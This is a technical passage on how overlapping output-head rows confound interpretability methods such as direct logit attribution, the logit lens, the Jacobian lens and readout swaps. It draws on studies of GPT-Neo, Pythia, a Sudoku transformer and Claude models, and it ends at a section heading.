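The coefficient from y₁ to y₂ estimates how much an input's dot product with y₂ rises for each unit rise in its dot product with y₁. If y₁ and y₂ are the output-layer rows for tokens A and B, this is the expected rise in B's logit per unit rise in A's. Doubling B's row doubles the coefficient from A to B and halves the one from B to A, but leaves the cosine unchanged.

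The formula follows from splitting an input x into two parts. If x · y₁ = k, the part of x along y₁ is k·y₁ / |y₁|², and the rest is perpendicular to y₁. Dunefsky and Cohan assume that x has a fixed length and is otherwise equally likely to point in any direction. The perpendicular part then averages to zero, so the expected value of x · y₂ is k times the coupling coefficient. They also derive the highest and lowest possible values of x · y₂. The gap between these values is proportional to the sine of the angle between y₁ and y₂, so the coefficient predicts x · y₂ more accurately when the cosine is close to 1.

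They applied this to weighted sums of logits, which they call observables, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". For each observable, they worked backwards through an attention head's weights to find a feature vector. The dot product of this vector with the attention head's input measures how much that input raises or lowers the observable. Because the weights in "she" minus "he" sum to zero, adding c to every row of the output head doesn't change the feature vector.

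To test the coefficient, they ran about a million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, through GPT-Neo-1.3B. At three attention heads, they fitted a line predicting the dot product for "her" minus "him" from the dot product for "she" minus "he". An accurate coefficient should match the slope of that line. r² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Attention head | Cosine | Coupling coefficient | Fitted slope | r² | Cosine squared |
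|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, head 14 | 0.988 | 0.712 | 0.769 | 0.957 | 0.977 |
| Layer 15, head 13 | 0.982 | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.952 | 0.964 |
| Layer 13, head 11 | 0.935 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.819 | 0.875 |

The coefficient was never off by more than about 8%. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, r² would equal the squared cosine. In every case r² was slightly lower, so the assumption of equal variation was imperfect but close enough here.

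But this was an easy test, because all three cosines were above 0.93. At a cosine of 0.5, the sine is 0.87, compared with 0.15 for the attention head in layer 17, so individual inputs could differ much more from the prediction. Dunefsky and Cohan tested vectors at the inputs of attention heads, not rows of the output head. For rows, the slope over real text is (w_aᵀ Σ w_b) / (w_aᵀ Σ w_a), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. This equals the coupling coefficient if the hidden states vary equally in all directions.

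### What models with the same predictions have in common

Adding c is not the only way to change cosines without changing predictions. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, study which properties two models must share if they assign the same next-token probabilities after every text. Suppose both have hidden states of size d, and in one of them the hidden states and the differences between rows each span all d dimensions. An invertible matrix M then connects the two models:

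h = M h̃ and w_i − w_0 = M⁻ᵀ (w̃_i − w̃_0)

where the tilde marks the second model, token 0 is any fixed reference token and M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M, transposed. They adapt this result from earlier work and extend it to models with hidden states of different sizes, where only the parts of the vectors that affect the dot products have to correspond.

They don't discuss cosines, but it follows that the predictions don't determine the cosines between token vectors, even after centring, because M can change angles. Suppose the three-token model outputs the hidden state (x, y), which gives A, B and C the logits x, 0.6x + 0.8y and y. Another model outputs (x, 0.6x + 0.8y) and has the token vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.75, 1.25). Its logits are identical, but its centred cosine between A and B is −0.85 instead of −0.55. The covariance-weighted overlap is the same in both models because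 it depends only on the logits.

A's and B's rows overlap in the original model but are at right angles in the other, where the body makes the second number depend on the first. The same coupling between the logits therefore comes from the head in the original model and from the body in the other. A researcher can't tell the two models apart from their predictions alone and has to examine the weights and hidden states of the particular network.

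Parallel differences between token vectors stay parallel after the change, even though angles in general can change. If w_1 − w_0 is β times w_3 − w_2, then log(p_0/p_1) is β times log(p_2/p_3) after every text. Marconato and colleagues prove the converse, ignoring any parts of the rows that never affect the predictions. The exact parallelogram of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" is the case β = 1, so every model with the same predictions must have it too.

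The paper proves a similar result for relations between hidden states. For example, one hidden state may come from a text and a second from the same text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the part of the second state that matters for the answer may be a fixed linear function of the first state, plus a constant. Under the paper's conditions, if this is true of one model, it is true of every model with the same predictions.

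Real models share more than these theorems require. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers regularly find parallel structures that equivalent models need not share, and suggest that the training algorithm or architecture may favour some equivalent models over others. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* also found similar cosines across separately trained models. The cosines in a trained head are therefore not arbitrary, even though the predictions don't determine them.

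### Predicted and observed coupling

Within one network, a corrected overlap can show how strongly the head would couple two tokens for a given change in the hidden state. If the change Δh is known, token b's logit shifts relative to the average logit by exactly (w_b − w̄) · Δh, where w_b is token b's row of the output matrix and w̄ is the average row. If Δh is unknown, the coupling coefficient gives an expected value for the shift, which depends on how the hidden states vary.

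Neither calculation can show whether the body adds to the link. Suppose the coefficient from A to B, computed with centred rows, is 0.6, but over real text B's centred logit rises by 0.9 for each unit of A's. The extra 0.3 might arise because the body also promotes B whenever it promotes A, or because hidden states vary widely, for unrelated reasons, in a direction that both rows share. Weighting by the covariance would give 0.9 in both cases, because Σ already reflects all the body's effects on the hidden states. Even an observed slope of 0.6 wouldn't rule out an internal dependency, since the body could promote B in some contexts and suppress it in others.

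## Reading components and earlier layers through the output head

Row overlaps describe the head alone. To find out which part of the body raised a token's logit, researchers take the hidden state apart and multiply each piece by the head separately. This method, direct logit attribution, works because the hidden state is a running sum. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write a token's logit as a sum with one term for each attention block, one for each feed-forward block and one for the input token's own vector. With the final normalization included, the sum is

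z_i = Σ_c (w_i · o_c) / s

Here o_c is the output of component c, and s is the number by which normalization divided the total on that run. (The rows can absorb any fixed rescaling of individual entries.) The terms add up to the logit only if s stays at its actual value. A term doesn't predict what would happen without the component, because removing the component would change both s and the input to every later layer.

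Row overlap affects every term. In the three-token example, the rows are A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1). Suppose an attention block writes (2, 0), a feed-forward block writes (0, 1), and s is 1.

| Component | Output | Credit for A | Credit for B | Credit for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention block | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Feed-forward block | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |

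Both components get credit for B, although one wrote along A's row and the other along C's. The arithmetic is correct, and B's logit is 2.0, but this doesn't show that either component computed anything about B. In a full vocabulary, a component that writes along one token's row gets credit for every token whose row has a positive overlap with that row, and appears to suppress every token whose row has a negative overlap.

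### A Sudoku model with overlapping rows

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. Its vocabulary has 729 tokens for placing a digit in a cell, such as a 7 in row 1, column 4, plus a few markers. The hidden state has only 576 numbers, so the tokens' output vectors have to overlap, and their overlaps follow the rules of the puzzle. The vectors for two placements of the same digit in the same grid row have a cosine of 0.2, or 0.37 if the placements also share a box. The vectors for unrelated placements are nearly at right angles.

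Suppose an attention head suppresses only "7 in row 1, column 4" by writing −5 times that token's row of the output head, where all rows have length one. The logit for 7 falls by 1.85 in each of the two other cells in the same grid row and box, and by 1 in each of the six remaining cells in the grid row. The attributions would look like a weak form of the rule that a digit appears once per row, even though the attention head acted on only one cell.

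Kniazev and Fijalkow found attention heads whose attributions follow the puzzle's rules. One of them attends to three neighbouring columns. When a digit is already in one of these columns, the attention head lowers the logits for that digit throughout the column and slightly raises them in the other two. When the digit is absent, it raises them throughout the column. Kniazev and Fijalkow present the cosines in an appendix as evidence that the output head is organized around the puzzle's structure. They don't treat the cosines as a confound, so that interpretation is an inference from their numbers.

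They also checked the attributions by replacing an attention head's output with its average over 1,280 other puzzles. For three heads, this raised the logits of illegal placements in the relevant part of the grid by 0.94 to 1.69, and slightly lowered those in a comparison area. These heads therefore help suppress illegal moves. But the altered hidden states still pass through the same overlapping rows, so the test can't show whether a head computes something for each cell or relies on the overlap to spread a simpler signal.

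In this model, the overlap may be useful. Sudoku bars a digit from a whole grid row at once, and adding a vector along the sum of the output head's nine relevant rows moves each of the nine logits by 1 + 2 × 0.37 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.94 times as much as if those rows were at right angles. The overlap should be counted when testing whether the attention head enforces the rule, and is a confound only when testing what the attention head itself has computed.

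Attributions through the head can be clear even when its rows overlap. In the last feed-forward block, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each become active when only one digit is possible in a particular cell. When multiplied by the head, such a neuron's output raises the logits of that cell's nine placements by 3.00 on average and changes those of other empty cells by only −0.02. This is possible because a vector can have large dot products with nine rows and near-zero ones with the rows that overlap them.

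### Attributing a difference between two logits

Researchers can remove part of the overlap by explaining why a model preferred one token to another. For tokens a and b, component c contributes

(w_a − w_b) · o_c / s

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues apply this to the sentence opening "A report about the Impressionists". The verb should agree with "report", although the plural noun "Impressionists" is nearer. GPT-2 small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1.

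Their method, ALTI-Logit, divides each attention block's contribution among the positions it attends to. By the middle layers, the vector at each position mixes information from several words, so the method also estimates each word's share of the vector and divides the contribution accordingly. In one illustration, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit. If the word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. When comparing "has" with "have", ALTI-Logit attributes most of the difference to "report". Three established methods, two based on gradients and one on deleting words, did not pick out "report" and disagreed with one another. ALTI-Logit's results also matched the grammatically relevant words better than theirs did on collections of similar test sentences.

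The difference between the "has" and "have" logits cancels whatever moves both equally, so it leaves out anything a component writes along the part that the two tokens' rows share. That part is probably large, because both words are common forms of the same verb.

Overlap with other tokens can still affect the score. If the rows for "is" and "was" are closer to "has" than to "have", a component that promotes "is" gets credit for choosing "has" over "have". That credit might be reasonable, since the component may have detected a singular subject, but the score doesn't show whether it did anything specific to "has". The score also depends on the comparison token, and the same component could get little credit if "has" were compared with "had" instead.

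The subtraction can also hide a real effect. The Sudoku neurons raise the logits of all nine digits in a cell by almost the same amount (standard deviation 0.10), so comparing two digits in that cell would show almost none of a neuron's effect. But when Kniazev and Fijalkow took the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill and replaced their output with its average, the correct placement's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. These neurons help determine which cell the model fills, so the comparison token must come from another cell.

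### The logit lens

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, applies the final normalization and the head to the state h_ℓ at an earlier layer ℓ:

lens scores = W · norm(h_ℓ)

Apart from the divisor, each score is the sum of a token's direct logit attributions up to that layer, so the lens has the same problem with overlap. If the body has so far written only (2, 0), the lens gives B a score of 1.2. A list of the top tokens at a middle layer may therefore contain one token for an idea the body has computed and several others that are there because their rows are similar. Subtracting one token's lens score from another's again removes what the two tokens share, but it leaves the differences in their overlaps with other tokens.

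The lens can also mislead at early layers, where the body may store information in directions that later layers still have to convert. Multiplying such a state by W gives every token a score, but the scores may have little to do with how the information eventually affects the output. This matters less near the output. In the Sudoku model, just before the last feed-forward block, the lens ranked the correct digit first among the nine for its cell in 98.77% of about 1.07 million forced placements.

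### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, try to correct for the conversion that later layers carry out. Their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in the state at layer ℓ changes the last layer's state. A Jacobian is a matrix that holds the rate of change of each output number with respect to each input number. They average it over a thousand prompts, over positions t in each prompt, and over the same and all later positions t′:

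J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with J_ℓ replaced by the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens is meant to list words that the state would make the model more likely to use at some point, not only as the next token.

The formula still ends in W. Token i's score depends, apart from normalization, on the dot product of h_ℓ with the vector v_i = J_ℓᵀ w_i, and the overlap of two such vectors is

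v_a · v_b = w_aᵀ J_ℓ J_ℓᵀ w_b

J_ℓ can increase or reduce the overlap between two rows, but two identical rows stay identical at every layer. J_ℓ also preserves any linear equation between rows exactly. For example, if the rows for "king", "woman", "queen" and "man" form a parallelogram, so do their lens vectors, and a state that holds both "king" and "woman" will give misleadingly high scores to "queen" and "man".

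One of Gurnee and colleagues' examples could contain this effect. They gave a model a list of words, and after it had read only "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The body may have activated all these ideas. But if sea-related words have overlapping vectors, the lens could show a similar list even if the state contained only "shark".

They partly address this by looking for a small set of lens vectors whose positive multiples add up to the state. They note that this usually gives a less redundant list than ranking the dot products, because the vectors overlap. With the vectors A, B and C from the three-token example, the state (2, 0) has a dot product of 1.2 with B, but the decomposition needs only 2A. The decomposition isn't always unique, since the state (2, 1) equals both 2A + C and 1.25A + 1.25B, each of which uses two vectors.

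At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors improved the fit by more than random directions did. Together they explained at most 10% of the state's variation beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Random directions are a weak control for row overlap, though, because they lack the common directions that training gives the rows.

### Swapping one idea for another

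Better evidence comes from experiments that change the state and let the remaining layers run. To exchange tokens s and t, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors in a matrix V and find the amounts c of each that best describe the state. They then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the state alone:

c = V⁺h, h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, solves for both amounts together, and σ swaps them. Solving for them together accounts for the overlap between s and t, which two separate dot products would count twice, but not for their overlap with other tokens.

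In one test, the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the top answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions with a similar unspoken step. Among Anthropic's Claude models, the swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

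The researchers acknowledge that overlap could confound this result. The lens vector for "spider" might already contain part of the vector for "8", so swapping in "ant" would also bring in some "6". To test this, they compared swapping the intermediate idea with swapping the answer directly, starting from different layers. If the first swap worked only because it also changed the answer directly, both should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the swap of the intermediate idea took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that later layers used "ant" to compute "6". This is good evidence that the number depends on the animal inside the model, although it doesn't rule out some contribution from overlap in individual prompts.

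Another experiment weakens the case for a pure overlap explanation. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. In one example, they swapped France for China, and the model correctly answered "Beijing", "Chinese" or "Asia" depending on the prompt. If the vector for "China" merely overlapped with the vectors for those words, the swap would have promoted all three in every prompt, so the body must have combined the country with the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

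The same intervention can affect one task and not another. With a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed the author it suggested from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. Over eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer about the language or author but almost none of the continuations, although "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks. A word's presence in the lens therefore doesn't show that the model is using it for the current task.

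Gurnee and colleagues also tested vectors found without the lens, from average states over prompts about the same idea. They split each vector into a part that a few lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder, then repeated the swaps with each part on two tasks. One task required the model to name something it was thinking of, and the other required it to answer a question with an unstated intermediate step.

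| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers when naming it | New answer first after an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part built from lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant lens amounts held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

The part built from lens vectors accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the first task and 10–15% in the second. The result for naming follows partly from the method, because lens vectors are defined as the directions that most directly promote a word. The second result is stronger, because the model never outputs the swapped idea.

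The order in which results appear gives some further support. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 only near the end. Overlap among number tokens wouldn't explain why the results follow the order of the calculation, though it could put wrong numbers on the list. An experiment that copied activations between runs found the same order.

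### Outside checks on the Jacobian lens

Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review the work. The reviewer considered whether "Paris" might be "France" plus a direction for capital cities, in which case the model could add the two without a separate reasoning step. The reviewer thought this unlikely because the two swaps differed in depth. In a partial reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the intermediate idea and swapping the answer were about equally effective in some prompts. The reviewer expects the lens to produce false positives and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The review is one expert's judgement, and its experiments were preliminary and used a single set of 25 fitting prompts instead of a thousand.

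An attempt to use the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. On 60 test prompts, the experimenter compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The lens isn't mainly meant for predicting the next token, but it also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead. Refitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help.

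The experiment is weak evidence about larger models, because the biggest model tested had 355 million parameters and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. It also provides little evidence about swaps, since it only compared rankings. It does show how the head can distort a comparison between lenses. GPT-2's final normalization adds a fixed vector, which the head turns into a fixed bonus for each token. This bonus correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. One heavily pruned version of the Jacobian lens seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but its top-ranked token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

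The text used to fit a lens also affects which tokens it shows. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese, then applied both to the same states. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses' top tokens differed on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed on only 1–10%. In Qwen3.5-9B, for a Chinese question about the capital of the UK, a lens fitted on English showed "London" and one fitted on Chinese showed the Chinese word for London.

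This weakens Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that the model in some sense thinks in English. On a Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small", their lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger", and swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to match. But the English words in the lens could reflect the text used to fit it, and if the vectors for "big" and its Chinese equivalent overlap, swapping one would also change the other. So the swap shows that the direction affects the answer without establishing which language it belongs to.

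### Splitting a score into features that rows share

Sparse Readout Prism tackles overlap by breaking the rows themselves into parts. He and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each row from a small selection of reusable directions, or features:

w_v = μ + Σ_i z_v,i d_i + r_v

Here μ is the average row, d_i is a feature, z_v,i is the amount of that feature in token v's row, and r_v is the part that the method fails to reproduce. In the main experiments each row can use up to 256 features, from a set 32 times as large as the hidden state. If h̃ is the state that a lens passes to the head, the difference between the scores of tokens A and B becomes

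Σ_i (z_A,i − z_B,i)(h̃ · d_i) + h̃ · (r_A − r_B)

The average row cancels. Each term in the sum gives one feature's contribution, and the last term gives the error. For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The features accounted for 20.43 and the error for −0.06. The largest contributions came from features related to software defects.

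Across 8,009 such differences in six models, the median error was 10.1% of the original difference. The best simpler method, which rebuilt the relevant direction from nearby rows, had a median error of 28.9%. The features favoured the correct token in 92.6% of cases, but they were less reliable when scores were close. In a separate test on five models, they identified which of the top two tokens scored higher only 82.4% of the time. The explanations are also long. In Qwen3.5-2B, it took a median of 76 features to account for 80% of the total contributions, ignoring sign.

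To check that the features carry meaning, He and colleagues used them to identify which sense an ambiguous word had in a text. They used labelled examples to choose eight features for each sense, then tested the features on new texts. In three models, the features identified the sense with a balanced accuracy of 80–92%. When the researchers shuffled the sense labels before choosing the features, accuracy fell to about 41%. A classifier using the full state reached 92–97%.

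The method can show that two tokens score highly for the same reason. For example, the scores for "London" and its Chinese equivalent had the same largest feature. When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token, the two tokens' scores had the same largest feature in 44% of cases in Qwen3.5-9B and 60–61% in Ministral. Two apparently different readings can therefore come largely from one direction in the state.

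The features can't show why the body wrote along their directions. A shared feature raises the score of "London" in both English and Chinese, whether the body computed the English word, the Chinese word or the city. The ambiguity moves from tokens to features, which helps when the features are easier to interpret. The features also depend on the training run, so two equally accurate sets of features can divide the same score differently.

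### Effects that the head does not show

A component can affect the answer even if direct logit attribution gives it a score of zero, because the method counts only what reaches the head unchanged. If a later layer converts the component's output into an answer, the method credits the later layer.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied this with function vectors. A function vector is the average state on prompts that include worked examples of a task, minus the average state on prompts without them. Adding it to the state at one layer can make a model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's first letter, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 10 of the 72 task-model pairs, adding the vector worked more than 10% of the time, but the logit lens put the right token in its top ten less than 10% of the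 time at every layer. The reverse happened in only three pairs.

The function vectors themselves also looked meaningless when read through the output head. Even some that worked more than 90% of the time gave fragments such as "deo" and "aday" as their top tokens. This makes sense if later layers use the vectors to select which task to perform. The vectors usually worked best when added at early layers, while correct answers appeared in the lens only at much later ones.

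Nadaf's largest gaps probably overstate the effect, because the two measurements differ. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the function vector succeeded up to 88% of the time, while the lens found the answer at most 5.6% of the time. But adding the vector counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, whereas the lens had to find the answer's first token at a single position, in a run without the vector. The 5.6% came from layer 32, the last one, where the lens shows essentially the model's own next-token prediction. The low figure therefore suggests that the model wasn't about to output the capital, rather than that the head missed a hidden answer.

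A test with a more flexible decoder avoids some of these problems. Nadaf trained small neural networks to predict the answer from the state, and tested them on words that weren't in their training data. As a control, he trained identical networks on shuffled answers. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the logit lens ranked the right letter in its top ten at most 8% of the time. The trained network reached 91% at layer 38 of 42, compared with 35% for the control. The state therefore contained information about the letter that the head didn't turn into a high score for the right token.

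Such networks recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. No decoder recovered it in the other five, though a more powerful one might have. The control was essential for the task of naming an object's colour, where the networks scored 82–88% but networks trained on shuffled answers did at least as well. There are so few colours that a network can score highly by listing the common ones.

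Normalization can hide an effect even in the last layer. Some models have **entropy neurons**, which write mostly in directions where the head's rows have almost no component, so their direct attribution is close to zero for every token. But their output makes the vector longer, so normalization divides it by a larger number. This shrinks all the logit differences and makes the model less certain.

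Suppose each of the three token rows has a third number, set to 0, and normalization scales every vector to length 2. The vector (2, 0, 0) gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.631, 0.284 and 0.085. A neuron then adds (0, 0, 2), which has a dot product of zero with all three rows. Normalization turns the sum into (1.41, 0, 1.41), and the probabilities become 0.552, 0.314 and 0.134. Direct logit attribution with a fixed divisor attributes none of these changes to the neuron. A researcher can measure the neuron's effect by removing its output twice, once with the old divisor and once with a recomputed one, and comparing the predictions.

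## Changing the output head while the hidden state stays fixed

The lenses and attributions described so far all start from a model's own head. Replacing the head while keeping the hidden state fixed is another way to find out what the head contributes. Any change in a token's logit must then come from the new head, because everything else is the same.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "readout swap", which uses checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training. The swap multiplies the hidden state from one checkpoint by the output head, or "readout", from another. For example, at step 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the open model Pythia-1B scored "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the same hidden state is multiplied by the head from the end of training, "are" scores higher.

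The group, which also developed Sparse Readout Prism, studies when a model learns something and doesn't discuss false links between tokens. But swapping the output head in the same way could test such a link. If two logits rise together under one head but not another, for the same hidden states, the link depends at least partly on the head.

### Dividing a change between head and body

Between two checkpoints, both the hidden state h and the row w_v of token v change. The new logit is (h + Δh) · (w_v + Δw_v), so the change in the logit is

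Δz_v = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

The first term is the effect of changing the hidden state under the old head. The second is the effect of changing the head while keeping the old hidden state, which is what swapping the head measures. The third, the cross term, is zero unless both the head and the hidden state changed.

Suppose the second number in a model's hidden state is positive after plural subjects and negative after singular ones. After "The keys to the cabinet", the early hidden state is (0, 1). In the early head, the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (1, 0), so the second number has no effect and the two words tie. Later the hidden state is (0.5, 2) and the difference between the rows is (1, 1), which puts "are" ahead by 2.5. Of that 2.5, the hidden-state term contributes 0.5, and the head term and the cross term contribute 1 each.

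The head's share of the 2.5 is 40% if we assign the cross term to the body, 80% if we assign it to the head and 60% if we split it equally between them. He and colleagues keep the cross term separate, which avoids an arbitrary choice but means that a swap can't account for the whole change.

### Information that the model's own head doesn't express

Most of the tests offer a correct token and a wrong one, such as "are" and "is". For the hidden state of checkpoint t and the head of checkpoint s, the margin between them is

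m = h⁽ᵗ⁾ · (w⁽ˢ⁾_correct − w⁽ˢ⁾_wrong)

Native expression is the share of test items with a positive margin when the hidden state and head come from the same checkpoint. The oracle readout sweep keeps the hidden state fixed, swaps in the head of every other checkpoint except the last, and takes the highest share any of them reaches. Availability is the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the same hidden states. All three have a chance level of 50%.

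The comparison of these measures used Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, whose heads are untied. The table includes only tasks on which a probe of the untrained model scored no better than about 60%, so that later success reflects something the model learned. For these results, the best alternative head was chosen on half of the items and scored on the other half.

| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own head, step 512 | Best other head, step 512 | Own head, end of training |
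|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" (are/is) | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" (appears/appear) | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 6.9B, "Katherine can't help" (herself/himself) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" (are/is) | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1B, "The judge by the street" (appears/appear) | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
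| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" (likes/like) | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

In five of the six cases, the hidden state contained the answer at step 512, although the model's own head did no better than chance. The exception was the pronoun task, where the probe and the head improved together. The head may have lagged behind the probe only briefly, since for the first two kinds of sentence it had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested.

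A slow head can't fully explain these gaps. If the head's slow learning were the only problem, one of the later heads should have worked with the step-512 hidden states, but none of those in the sweep did. The probe can use any direction in the hidden state, whereas a head can compare two tokens only along the difference between their rows. The body probably also had to move the information into directions a head could use.

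Some gaps between the probe and the model's own head remained at the end of training. In the 6.9B model, on sentences like "The author that admires the senators", the probe scored 1.00 and the head scored 0.75. Even 0.75 overstates the head's performance, because the test compares only two verbs. The correct verb was never the model's top choice from the full vocabulary.

### Does the head lag behind the body?

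There is better evidence that the head lags behind the hidden states in ordinary next-token prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's step-256 head with its step-1,000 head, while keeping the step-256 hidden states, lowered the loss by 1.50 nats. This is about a 4.5-fold increase in the geometric mean probability of the right token. With step-512 hidden states, the loss fell by 0.15 nats.

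English made up about 97% of the training text but only 2.3% of this test. For step-256 hidden states, the best head swap improved predictions on English by only 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 head made them worse by 0.73 nats. So the large early lag appears mainly in languages that the model rarely saw.

The rows change a lot early in training. He et al. tested whether a classifier could use a token's row in Pythia-160M to identify which of 35 dictionary categories the token belonged to, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from chance to 0.87 over training, and all 35 categories passed the researchers' threshold by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through. Word frequency, word length and similar properties didn't account for the result. This suggests that many of the overlaps between related words, which can produce head-induced dependencies, form very early.

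Those shared directions affect particular answers. The researchers broke the rows into sparse features, this time using one set of features for all 32 checkpoints. They rebuilt the final head from these features, applied it to hidden states from step 1,000, and got 90% of the "are"/"is" items right. Removing eight of the features lowered accuracy to 49%, while removing eight comparable ones instead raised it to 93%.

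### Reasons to distrust a swap

A head from another checkpoint was trained with different hidden states, so a poor score may only mean that the head and hidden states don't match. This problem grows later in training, when hidden states work well only with heads from nearby checkpoints. A poor score can also come from a faulty checkpoint. With hidden states from step 47,000, Pythia-1B's loss was 2.50 nats with the step-102,000 head, 5.55 with the step-116,000 head and 2.95 with the step-130,000 head.

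A high score can also be hard to interpret. On the "are"/"is" items, using the final head with Pythia-1B's step-1,000 hidden states raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. When He and colleagues rotated the final head to match the step-1,000 head as closely as possible before using it, accuracy fell to 0.566. Rotation doesn't change the cosines between centred rows, so the gain can't come from row overlaps alone; it depends on how the rows line up with the hidden state.

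It isn't obvious whether to trust the rotated or the unrotated version. One reason not to rotate is that the two checkpoints come from the same training run, so their coordinates may well have kept much of their meaning. The rotation also has to fit about 50,000 rows at once, and it might distort the one direction that separates "are" from "is".

Normalization causes a further problem. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned gain. If training doubles one gain and halves the matching column of the head, no prediction changes. But combining the old hidden state with the new head would halve that number's contribution to every logit. A swap can therefore show a difference between two checkpoints that make identical predictions. (Adding the same vector to every row, which can change cosines completely, has no effect on the result of a swap.)

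In their main comparison, the researchers picked the best head after scoring every item, so its score is an upper bound for any single head in the sweep. Picking the head this way would exaggerate a success, but at step 512 even the best head scored at chance on the "are"/"is" items, which makes the sweep less of a worry.

Probes need more care because a linear probe is a small output head trained on the task's labels instead of on text. It can succeed by using information unrelated to what the model learned. Before the model had any training, probes scored 0.86 or more on number comparisons such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", and a probe reached 0.93 on identifying who received a gift. In the number comparisons, the same numbers appeared in the probe's training and test items, so the probe could learn a value for each number. The gaps on these tasks are therefore poor evidence that the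 body had learned something that didn't show in the head's output.

A probe can also miss information. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that linear probes overlook information stored in nonlinear form, while a sufficiently flexible probe may succeed through its own computing power. In *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026) separate the possible causes of a wrong prediction:

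average loss = H(C|X) + I(C;X|Z) + E[KL(p‖q)]

C is the correct answer, X is the input, and Z is the representation that the head or probe receives. The first term is the uncertainty about C that remains even with the full input, and the second is the information about C that Z has lost. The third measures how far the predictions q are from p, the best predictions that Z allows. A low loss shows that Z is missing little information about C, but a high loss could come from any of the three terms. Santoso and colleagues therefore point out that the failure of a fixed linear head doesn't prove that information is missing.

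### How the head trains the body

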